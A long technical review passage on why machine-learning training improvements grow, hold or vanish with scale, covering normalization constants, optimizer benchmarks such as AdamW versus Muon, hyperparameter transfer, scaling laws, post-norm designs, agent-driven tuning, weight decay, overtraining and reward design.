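The first cause was a constant in the normalization step. That step divides each vector by √(v + ε), where v is the average squared entry and ε is a tiny number, usually 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. At the start of training v is about 1/d with ordinary weights and 1/d² with small ones, so the normalized vector comes out at √(v/(v + ε)) of its intended size:

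| Model | d | Ordinary weights | Small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 768 | 99.6% | 38% |
| 1.5B | 2,048 | 99.0% | 15% |

ε makes almost no difference with ordinary weights, but it dominates the sum when the weights are small, and the effect is worse in the wider model. When Hang and colleagues reduced ε to 10⁻¹², the 1.5B model's loss fell by about 0.038 with small weights and by about 0.001 with ordinary ones.

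The second cause was the *attention sink*, a tendency of language models to put far too much attention on the first token. Small weights made it stronger, raising the first token's average share of attention by about 11 percentage points. The researchers added a gate that multiplies each attention output by a learned number between 0 and 1. After ε was reduced, the gate lowered the loss by a further 0.047 with small weights but only 0.004 with ordinary ones.

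Adding these figures gives a total benefit from small initialization of 0.003 + 0.037 + 0.043 ≈ 0.08 at 1.5 billion parameters, more than the 0.05 first seen in the small model. Across eight benchmarks, the adjusted 1.5B model averaged 25.0% when initialized with small weights and 22.5% with ordinary ones. Hang and colleagues saw the same pattern in *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They do not report how much results vary between seeds, but the two repairs changed the loss by far more than the hardware difference did in the other study.

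The loss rose again when the initial weights were scaled below 1/d. At 1/d, each layer's contribution starts out about as large as the vector it is added to. Below that, the layers barely change their input at first.

This diagnosis also shows why testing modifications one at a time can mislead. With ordinary weights, reducing ε and adding the gate did almost nothing, and Zhao and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from combining a gate with QK-Norm. Keeping only changes that help on their own would have meant discarding both repairs and then, without them, small initialization too.

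### Which gains grew, held or vanished?

The clearest example of a gain that grew with scale is the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which changed how fast the loss falls with compute. Fundamental changes like this can also do worse with scale. Performer and MLP-Mixer also changed how tokens exchange information, and they fell further behind as they grew. The advantage of Adam and of the small improvements since 2017 stayed roughly constant. QK-Norm and the other modest changes that finished training at 3B also kept their benefit. That benefit may have grown, but we can't tell from a single baseline run.

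The Evolved Transformer led at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones, for reasons Tay and colleagues did not isolate. In the two cases where researchers propose a mechanism, the gain disappeared because something else changed with size. HybridNorm became unstable in a deeper network, and small initialization was affected by a constant that mattered more in a wider one. Engineers can look for such conflicts before starting a large run by checking which quantities in a design change with depth, width or text length and which stay fixed.

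## When a design fails at a new scale, is the design at fault or its settings?

Zhao and colleagues kept the same learning rate when they widened their models, but the best learning rate depends on width. HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion parameters could therefore come from the design or from that setting.

### Why a wider network needs a smaller learning rate

A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results:

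h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the inputs have a typical size of 1 and the random initial weights have the usual standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the width. The positive and negative terms in the weighted sum h mostly cancel, so the sum grows only with √n times the size of a typical term. At any width, h therefore starts at about √n × 1/√n = 1.

An update doesn't cancel in this way. The gradient for weight wᵢ is δxᵢ, where δ is the rate at which the loss changes with h. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so early in training it moves every weight by about the learning rate η, against the sign of its gradient. If the unit sees the same input again, h has changed by

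Δh ≈ −η × sign(δ) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

All n terms have the same sign, so the change is about η × n. For a different input the sum is smaller but still grows with n, because the same earlier layers produced both inputs and made them similar.

The learning rate η has to fall as 1/n for each step to change h by the same amount at every width n. A rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes 0.000625 at width 4,096. Keeping the rate at 0.01 would change h 16 times as much per step as at width 256.

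*Maximal update parametrization*, or μP, is a set of rules that lets every layer learn as fast as it can without becoming unstable. Greg Yang and colleagues derived the rules for Adam in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They showed that settings tuned on a small model can be reused on a large one and still be close to optimal in translation, language modelling and image classification.

μP gives the ratio between the rates at two widths, so someone still has to tune the small model. The derivation assumes very wide layers and a fixed batch size and number of steps, so it doesn't cover longer training. Deeper networks need further rules, one of which multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/L in a network of L layers.

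The rule for adjusting the learning rate to a network's width also differs between optimizers. Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales each update so that the update can stretch a layer's input by at most a fixed factor. As a result, Muon's learning rate should stay the same at every width if the layer has as many outputs as inputs. Adam's rule would make it 16 times too low at width 4,096. According to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), several large studies of Muon used Adam's rule or another incorrect shortcut.

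### Eleven optimizers against a well-tuned baseline

Most language models are trained with AdamW, which is the Adam optimizer plus *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025, revised October 2026), Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected that AdamW had often lost because nobody had tuned it properly.

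Several of those papers had taken AdamW's settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006, from the recipe for GPT-3, a much larger model. Changing only the learning rate made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. In one of the team's searches on a small model, the best rate was 0.008, about 13 times the rate in the GPT-3 recipe. A new optimizer that trained twice as fast as AdamW with the old settings might therefore have had no advantage over AdamW with a better learning rate.

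Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the standard amount of training data (about 20 tokens per parameter). For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing improved. They ran the full search for six combinations of model size and data amount. For six more, they searched only the settings whose best values had changed. They then fitted a formula to the results to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

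Optimizers that look alike had different best settings. Lion, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW did best with about 0.1. Giving every optimizer the same weight decay therefore favours whichever one it suits. Learning rate also affected the comparison, since doubling SOAP's removed its lead over a weaker optimizer. The best weight decay also depends on whether data are scarce, which the next section covers.

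After tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were matrix-based optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Kron, which multiply the matrix of a layer's gradients by other matrices, so the correction to one weight depends on the gradients of others. AdamW scales the correction to each weight separately. The matrix-based optimizers' speedup over AdamW fell from as much as 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size NAdamW, a small variation on AdamW, did about as well as Muon. On ten ability tests AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%.

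A speed-up of 1.1 here means AdamW needs 1.1 times as much data to reach the same loss. This figure excludes the extra arithmetic matrix-based optimizers do at each step, which a good implementation keeps below 10%. An overhead close to 10% would cancel the gain. The team also predicted from 16 runs that Muon would end slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that is nearly six times the size of their largest model.

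The best optimizer also depended on the amount of data. Muon led at one to four times the standard amount, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. Loss curves could also cross late in training, as the learning rate fell towards zero, so comparing optimizers halfway through a run can give the wrong ranking.

Even a comparison against a well-tuned baseline can mislead if a flaw in the training setup affected the tuning. The inventors of the Sophia optimizer had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best rate unusually low. Wen and colleagues used properly shuffled data and found no significant advantage for Sophia on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

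### Why another benchmark found different winners

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models and reached a different ranking. AdEMAMix and MARS ranked highest in their largest comparison, which used models with 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS corrects the gradient to reduce its noise.

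Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update. The noise in a batch's gradient estimate falls with the square root of the batch size, so optimizers that average out noise should gain more when batches are small. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning on small models with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000, partly because their hardware needed large batches to run efficiently.

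This explanation works better for AdEMAMix than for MARS. In Semenov and colleagues' runs, MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but rose to second place at 262,000. Batch size can't explain the comparison at 720 million parameters either, because those batches held a million tokens. Different tuning is a more plausible explanation. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, some of them carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked best at 520 million parameters.

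Semenov and colleagues also saw the effect of tuning in their own study. They tuned a 124-million-parameter model for runs of 2.1 billion tokens and at first kept those settings for longer runs. When they retuned for 16.8 billion tokens, SOAP and a version of Muon closed part of the gap to AdEMAMix.

A later benchmark, *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that no ranking of optimizers holds in general. It compared optimizers on language models with 60 million to a billion parameters and texts of 256 to 32,000 tokens, and on image classification. The ranking changed with model size, text length and type of task, and no optimizer was best on every measure.

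### Does the advantage really fade?

Qiu and colleagues think poorly scaled settings explain why studies of matrix-based optimizers have reached conflicting results. They derived a rule for adjusting each optimizer's settings to model width, and reduced weight decay in proportion to 1/width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo (an older matrix-based optimizer) remained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without correct scaling, the advantage soon vanished as the models grew.

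Small errors in settings can do this because loss falls slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute and 0.05 is at the low end of published estimates, a 1.4-fold compute advantage lowers loss by only 1.7% and a 1.1-fold advantage lowers it by 0.5%, so the dispute is over about 1.2% of the loss.

Both sides find that matrix-based optimizers beat a well-tuned AdamW on small models, by less than the factor of two that some papers claimed. They disagree about models above a billion parameters, where a full search for the best settings takes a lot of compute. Wen and colleagues ran a full search for AdamW on the 1.2-billion-parameter model, at one data budget, and their predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. They report no such check for Muon. If their formula predicts AdamW's settings better than Muon's, some of the decline in Muon's advantage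 is an artefact of its settings.

Qiu and colleagues showed that badly scaled settings can produce a decline like this one, but not that they caused the decline found by Wen and colleagues, who adjusted the learning rate for model size with a fitted formula instead of a derived rule. A full search of both optimizers' settings at 1.2 billion parameters would test the explanation directly. Muon has been used to train models with a trillion parameters, so it works at that scale, but measuring its advantage there would take an equally well-tuned AdamW run of the same size.

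Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, ask whether a better optimizer saves a fixed proportion of compute or changes how fast loss falls as models grow. In their toy model, which fits only the last layer of a random network, loss fell with an exponent of 0.31 using a stand-in for Muon and 0.16 using a stand-in for AdamW. With those exponents, Muon's advantage would grow with model size. Neither language-model study found such growth, and Ramani and Jain acknowledge that their model can't explain the decline Wen and colleagues report.

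### Scaling laws that appear only after a wide search

Poor settings can also distort the curves that engineers use to predict large models from small ones. A *scaling law* for language models usually has the form

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the *irreducible error*, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers have often found such laws unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters.

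In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on models with up to 268 million. They chose settings at random and varied how many combinations they tried at each size. With 4 combinations no law was visible, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate. It became clear with 64, but only 256 gave accurate predictions. How they counted parameters mattered far less, since all six methods gave a reasonable law.

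Small models need the wider search because a smaller share of their settings is good. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that at least one of four random tries is that good is 1 − 0.921⁴ ≈ 28% for the smaller model and 1 − 0.719⁴ ≈ 73% for the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%, so a researcher who gives every size the same four tries will usually underrate the smallest models.

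The number of settings that matter also falls as models grow. If g is the effective number of hyperparameters, random search with M tries leaves an expected shortfall proportional to M^(−2/g). Halving the shortfall takes four times as many tries when g is 4, but about 1.4 times as many when g is 1. The estimates of g approached 1 in the larger models.

The compute needed for a training run grows with the square of model size if data grow in proportion, so one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million. This suggests searching widely on small models, where each run takes little compute, and adjusting only slightly on large ones.

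Settings still matter on large models despite this finding. A margin of 0.1 would be 5% of the best loss even if that loss were as high as 2 bits per character, and 5% is about three times the difference that a 1.4-fold speed-up makes. A setting that is "near-optimal" by this measure can therefore hide the whole advantage of a better optimizer.

The laws also became unreliable when the team extrapolated them much more than tenfold in size. Estimates of the irreducible error varied widely between samples of 128 runs, and far from the data, those estimates determine which design appears best.

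### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The best-known case of settings distorting a scaling law concerned how to divide training compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most extra compute should go into a larger model. They estimated that the best number of parameters grew roughly as C^0.73, where C is compute, so 100 times the compute called for about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow equally, each by a factor of 10 for the same increase in compute. By then, developers had trained several very large models on too little data.

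*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2024 study in which Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to three choices: which parameters to count, whether to tune settings separately for each size, and how long to warm up the learning rate. During *warm-up*, the rate rises gradually from near zero, so the model learns little.

Suppose every run has the same number of warm-up steps. On a small compute budget, a larger model can train for only a few steps, and warm-up takes up many of them. The larger model therefore does badly, and the best size for that budget looks smaller than it is. On a large budget, warm-up hardly matters. If the true best sizes are 10 million parameters on the small budget and 100 million on one 100 times as large, the correct exponent relating model size to compute is 0.5. If warm-up makes the best size on the small budget look like 5 million, the apparent growth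 is 20-fold and the exponent becomes 0.65. The fitted line is then too steep, and anyone who extends it to a very large budget will build a model that is far too big.

### Where to put normalization

HybridNorm's failure belongs to an older argument over where in a Transformer to normalize. Write F for one part of a layer, either attention or the feed-forward network. The original Transformer used *post-norm*, which normalizes after the addition, while most current models use *pre-norm*, which normalizes before F:

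post-norm: new x = norm(x + F(x))

pre-norm: new x = x + F(norm(x))

Training sends gradients backwards through these steps. In pre-norm, gradients can reach x directly through the addition, but in post-norm they must also pass through the normalization, which divides by the spread of the vector's entries. If that shrank the gradient by 5% at each of the 96 parts of a 48-layer model, only 0.95⁹⁶ ≈ 0.7% of it would reach the model's input.

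Researchers took years to choose between pre-norm and post-norm. Pre-norm was proposed for language models in 2018, and a 2019 comparison found it better in most settings, but found post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. A 2020 theoretical analysis of gradients largely settled the question. Lourie and colleagues tested whether a wide search on small models would have settled it sooner.

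The experiment covered 128 random combinations of settings for pre-norm at each of three model sizes. For post-norm, it covered 511 at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. Pre-norm became much easier to tune as the models grew, while post-norm improved only slightly and many of its runs still clustered at a worse loss. Pre-norm also had the better scaling law over the sizes tested.

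Beyond those sizes, the answer depended on whether both designs were assumed to have the same irreducible error. If they do, pre-norm stays ahead, but if each has its own, the fitted curves eventually cross and post-norm wins. The team preferred pre-norm because it led where the data were strongest and because a design is of little use if nobody can find good settings for it. They already knew the accepted answer, so this was not a blind test of their method.

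In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) have since tried to fix post-norm by changing its design. KiteNorm scales down what each part adds to x and normalizes the part's input as well as the sum. It also adds a penalty to the loss when the entries of a vector spread too widely before normalization. The table shows results for models with 1.3 billion parameters. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

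| Learning rate | Pre-norm perplexity | KiteNorm perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 16.04 | 17.39 |
| 0.0005 | 15.46 | 15.34 |
| 0.001 | 16.00 | 14.93 |
| 0.002 | 15.73 | 15.09 |
| 0.005 | Diverged | 16.05 |

At the lowest learning rate, pre-norm clearly outperforms KiteNorm, while at 0.001 KiteNorm leads by almost as much. When each uses its own best rate, KiteNorm leads by about 0.5. Comparing them at a single shared rate could have favored either design.

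Ordinary post-norm did worse than two alternatives even after tuning. In a 48-layer comparison with each design at its best learning rate, the best of three runs reached a perplexity of 24.8 with post-norm, 20.2 with pre-norm and 19.1 with KiteNorm. The original design was therefore partly at fault, at least with AdamW. The optimizer may matter too, since *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) reports that some partly post-norm models trained to a useful perplexity with Muon-type optimizers but failed with AdamW.

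KiteNorm's lead at 1.3 billion parameters needs confirmation. Pre-norm's scores rise and fall irregularly between neighbouring learning rates, so a finer search or more seeds might change its best result. The researchers also held the learning rate constant after warm-up in those runs, whereas most large models train with a falling rate. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can reverse as the rate falls, and the ranking of architectures might too.

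### Letting a program do the tuning

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, gave this kind of search to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. His *autoresearch* setup let the agent edit the training code of a small language model, train the model for up to five minutes and keep the edit if the result improved. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

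The best of 700 useless changes would score about 3.1 standard deviations above the average by luck alone, so the agent's improvements needed to be tested again. Karpathy applied all 20 changes to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12, and it trained 11% faster. This is good evidence that at least some of the improvements were real and still helped in a somewhat larger model. But the 11% is the combined effect of all 20 changes, not a measure of each one, and the larger model was still small by current standards. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts the autoresearch results among anecdotes about AI contributions to research.

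Some critics called the method a rediscovery of AutoML, the automated search for architectures and settings that large laboratories have used for years. Karpathy replied that older searches were far weaker than his agent, which can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* adds that the agent found interacting adjustments he had missed in months of tuning by hand.

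An agent can also fit its choices to the test conditions. *Auto-research*, by the newsletter writer adlrocha, describes a 10.5-hour session in which the largest single gain came from halving the batch size. If the processor handles tokens at the same speed, halving the batch size doubles the number of updates in a five-minute run. A run that lasts weeks has plenty of updates and may do better with larger, less noisy batches.

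Karpathy expects the leading labs to let groups of agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to increasingly large ones. The settings would have to change each time the model size increased, or a good idea could fail simply because nobody had rescaled the learning rate.

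## What happens when the objective or the training procedure changes?

Developers usually train language models with a weight decay of 0.1, a value that goes back to the GPT-3 recipe. They have had so much text that a model often trains on each document only once. That may change, because web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Developers who run out of new text will have to repeat old text, and Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay is then 8 to 32 times the usual value.

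### Weight decay when text is scarce

A model that trains repeatedly on the same text can *overfit*. It learns details of that text that do not help it predict anything else, and its loss on new text starts to rise. Weight decay, which AdamW applies along with its usual correction, limits this:

new weight = weight − η × correction − ηλ × weight

With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, a weight that gets no further gradient updates halves in about 6,900 steps. Raising λ to 3.2 shortens this to about 220 steps. A weight stays large only if gradients from the training text keep reinforcing it, so weight decay favours patterns common to many documents over the details of one.

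Kim and colleagues simulated data scarcity by limiting training data to 200 million tokens without limiting compute. With the usual weight decay, larger models hardly helped. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the data for each. They then tuned weight decay as well.

| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes over the text | Best weight decay |
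|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

Part of the rise in weight decay only offsets the lower learning rate, since the shrinkage per step is their product, ηλ. That product is 0.0024 for the smallest model and 0.0032 for the two largest.

With these settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the old recipe would have with 2.09 times as much text. A curve fitted to the four sizes predicts a loss approaching 3.43 as models grow further, compared with 3.75 for the old recipe. The 3.43 is an extrapolation, though repeating the fit with three seeds changed it by at most 0.02.

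The new weight decay value is not universal either. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave a predicted limit of 3.34, and training each model with more passes and less weight decay lowered it to 3.27. Averaging cancels some of the errors that each model makes by overfitting, so the weight decay that worked best for a single model was too strong when the models' predictions were averaged. Weight decay gave no benefit when the team continued training an existing Llama model on mathematical text.

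The best weight decay also depends on the objective. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained models with different weight decays, then finetuned each on new tasks, including six sets of reasoning problems. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.6 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best reasoning scores after finetuning. With 140 tokens per parameter, the best values were 0.1 for pretraining loss and 0.3 for reasoning. They tried only a few values in each case, so the exact optima are uncertain, but choosing by pretraining loss would usually have set weight decay too low for the finetuned model.

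### More pretraining, worse finetuning

More pretraining can make a model worse after finetuning, although developers generally assume that a better pretrained model also makes a better finetuned one. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested this assumption on published copies of OLMo-1B saved during its training. The researchers finetuned the copies to follow instructions, choosing the learning rate for each copy separately. Before finetuning, more pretraining always helped. After finetuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction-following and about 2% lower on general benchmarks than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, which put it at the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

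Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*. They attribute it to longer pretraining making a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. Near the end of pretraining, moving the weights a distance s raises the pretraining loss by about ½ks², where k is the curvature in the direction of the move. Error grows the same way around the best value of a hyperparameter. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.50 and a curvature of 1, and longer pretraining lowers the loss to 2.48 but raises the curvature to 3. If finetuning moves the weights by 0.2, the loss rises to 2.52 without the extra pretraining and 2.54 with it, so the extra pretraining did harm. If finetuning moves them by only 0.1, the losses are 2.505 and 2.495, so the extra pretraining helped. A lower learning rate in finetuning can therefore avoid the harm, provided that the smaller move is enough to learn the new task.

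Tuning the learning rate for each new task often did not prevent the harm from longer pretraining. Controlled tests on a model with 30 million parameters used the learning rate that worked best on each of six new tasks. Beyond some amount of pretraining, performance on the new task still got worse for two of them, and loss on general text got worse for four.

The same effect appears in a simple linear network that learns strong patterns first and weak ones later. If random noise then disturbs the weights, learning a pattern of strength σ changes the expected loss by cσ − σ², where c depends on the noise. With c = 0.1, learning a pattern of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.9, but learning one of strength 0.05 raises it by 0.0025. Late in training, only weak patterns remain to be learned, and learning each one adds more loss from noise than it removes.

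A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such harm up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the smaller model's decline began at around 2,500, so the larger model may not have been trained long enough for a decline to appear.

Two groups have since looked for the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute it more to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining than to the number of tokens. In a valley with curvature k, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance from the minimum from h to (1 − ηk)h. If k is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands further away than it started, so training cannot settle there. Lowering the rate raises this limit, which lets training settle in sharper valleys. Language models use other optimizers, for which the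 exact limit differs, but the measurements are consistent with this explanation. In two models whose developers had held the rate constant and then cut it, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the cut and then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3, forgetting after finetuning jumped at the same point.

Rofin and colleagues admit that this is a correlation. Still, it reveals a weakness in the OLMo-1B result. The copies came from a single run, and the later ones had both more tokens and a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with more tokens. But a longer run also takes more steps at low rates, so this result does not separate the effect of tokens from that of learning rate either.

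Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining itself in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. This is stronger evidence, though three of them also worked on the original study. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best balance between learning the new task and forgetting the old. A higher peak learning rate also helped, even when it made the pretrained model worse.

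Watts and colleagues also tried *sharpness-aware minimization*, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that increases the loss, measures the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss sharply. In a 60-million-parameter model trained this way, finetuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5, at equal loss on the code. The method roughly doubles the compute per step, so for a 1-billion-parameter model they used it only for the final 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training. That still reduced forgetting by 31% after finetuning on mathematics.

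### A reward fitted to one algorithm

In *reinforcement learning* an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, tries actions and receives numerical rewards. A *reward function*, usually written by a person, sets the reward for each situation, and the learning algorithm looks for behaviour that maximizes the discounted total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. A reward given only for success matches the goal exactly but can be hard to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps and adjust them until the agent learns. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight research teams who described their process had designed their rewards this way.

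*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a reward still works with another algorithm. The task is set in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% probability at each step. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

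In one study, researchers trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents ate. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07 between the two. Changing the learning rate produced a correlation of 0.11. For 107 functions written by people, the rankings under four algorithms had pairwise correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. Random variation between runs also lowers such correlations, but the largest differences persisted when the runs were repeated many times. One function that penalized every state except being neither hungry nor thirsty scored about 94,000 with γ = 0.8 and 13,000 with γ = 0.99.

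The first measurements of some of these differences were too high because the team picked out the most extreme cases. One function scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so nearly half of the original gap was luck, though the remaining gap is still large.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to solve the task in an hour. All the available algorithms could learn from the goal reward alone, yet 97% of the participants added other rewards. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. The researchers count this as overfitting. Their criterion is easy to meet, because a discarded function had to do much better with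 only one of three algorithms, and the comparison excluded the algorithm the participant had actually used.

More seriously, 16 of the 30 functions rewarded the wrong behaviour when food and water were far apart. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart. On a round trip, the agent earns about 9 × 0.3 on the way to the food, 10 × 1 while eating and 9 × (−1) on the thirsty walk back, which totals 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step. It earns 0.3 a step by staying at the water, so the best strategy is to drink forever. The participant had ranked the states sensibly but had not considered how the rewards add up, which Booth and colleagues found was the main cause of invalid functions.

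*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a check for this kind of error. It measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The check is useful only if the person's stated preferences are accurate.

### Networks that stop learning

Engineers normally train a network and then freeze it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training continues indefinitely. They trained one network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two ImageNet classes apart, such as cats and houses. Each task had 1,200 training images, which the network went through 250 times. The tasks do not get harder and each test covers only the current pair, so a fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning new tasks, not that it has forgotten old ones.

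The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy at every learning rate was close to or below that of a linear network trained from scratch on each task. Some of the learning rates that gave the highest accuracy early on also led to the largest declines.

In a second test, the researchers added classes to a larger image network five at a time and compared it with a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was ahead at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and its accuracy was 5% lower at 100. In a third test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. Its performance kept getting worse after the first change. When friction stayed constant, the robot improved for about 3 million steps,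 then got worse, and by 20 million steps it failed every attempt. A robot's own behaviour determines the data it learns from, so its training conditions shift even when friction is constant.

Many units in these networks had gone dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative, and its gradient is then zero too. If the sum becomes negative for every example, ordinary gradient steps no longer change the unit's own weights, so they cannot revive it that way. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a related warning sign: before a network fails on a new task, the loss for that task becomes flat in most directions, so gradient descent has little slope to follow. This is consistent with the benefit of flat valleys in finetuning. A flat loss on the old data protects what the model knows, but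 the model still needs a slope on the new data to learn.

Dohare and colleagues' fix, *continual backpropagation*, keeps replacing the least useful units with new random ones. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, it replaces one unit about every 200 steps. Each new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not affect the network's output at first, and the method protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn. Continual backpropagation removed the decline in the image test in which the number of classes grows. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it also kept the robot improving for all 50 million steps on the constant floor.

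The paper's results are less clear-cut than the claim in its summary that only methods that keep adding diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely. On the pairs of ImageNet classes, a penalty on large weights, which acts much like weight decay, was enough to keep the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. But the growing-classes network had such a penalty and still declined, and on the constant floor the penalty kept the robot's network weights too small for the robot to settle on a good way of walking. Adam, a standard optimizer for networks that are trained only once, made the loss of plasticity worse.

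Other work has changed the units themselves. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the game-playing algorithms DQN and Rainbow also lose their ability to learn, and that units which pass on both the positive and negative parts of their sums reduce the problem. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep networks with purely linear units do not lose plasticity. Such networks can represent only linear relations, so the authors looked for nonlinear networks that train in a similar way.

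Nobody has run such a test on a large language model, where even one training run is expensive. Han and colleagues found that weight decay makes language models easier to finetune, which is consistent with the same conclusion, but they tested one round of finetuning rather than thousands of tasks.

### Which failures does a new setting repair?

The case for re-tuning is clearest when training text is scarce, where stronger weight decay helped about as much as doubling the data. Re-tuning can also reduce the harm from overtraining, but the most effective settings are those used in pretraining. Someone who downloads a finished model can only lower the finetuning learning rate, and the model may then learn too little of the new task.

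A valid reward function that suits one algorithm may work with another if the second algorithm's discount factor or learning rate is changed. But if the reward makes endless drinking the best strategy, a better algorithm will only find that strategy sooner, so a person has to rewrite the reward.

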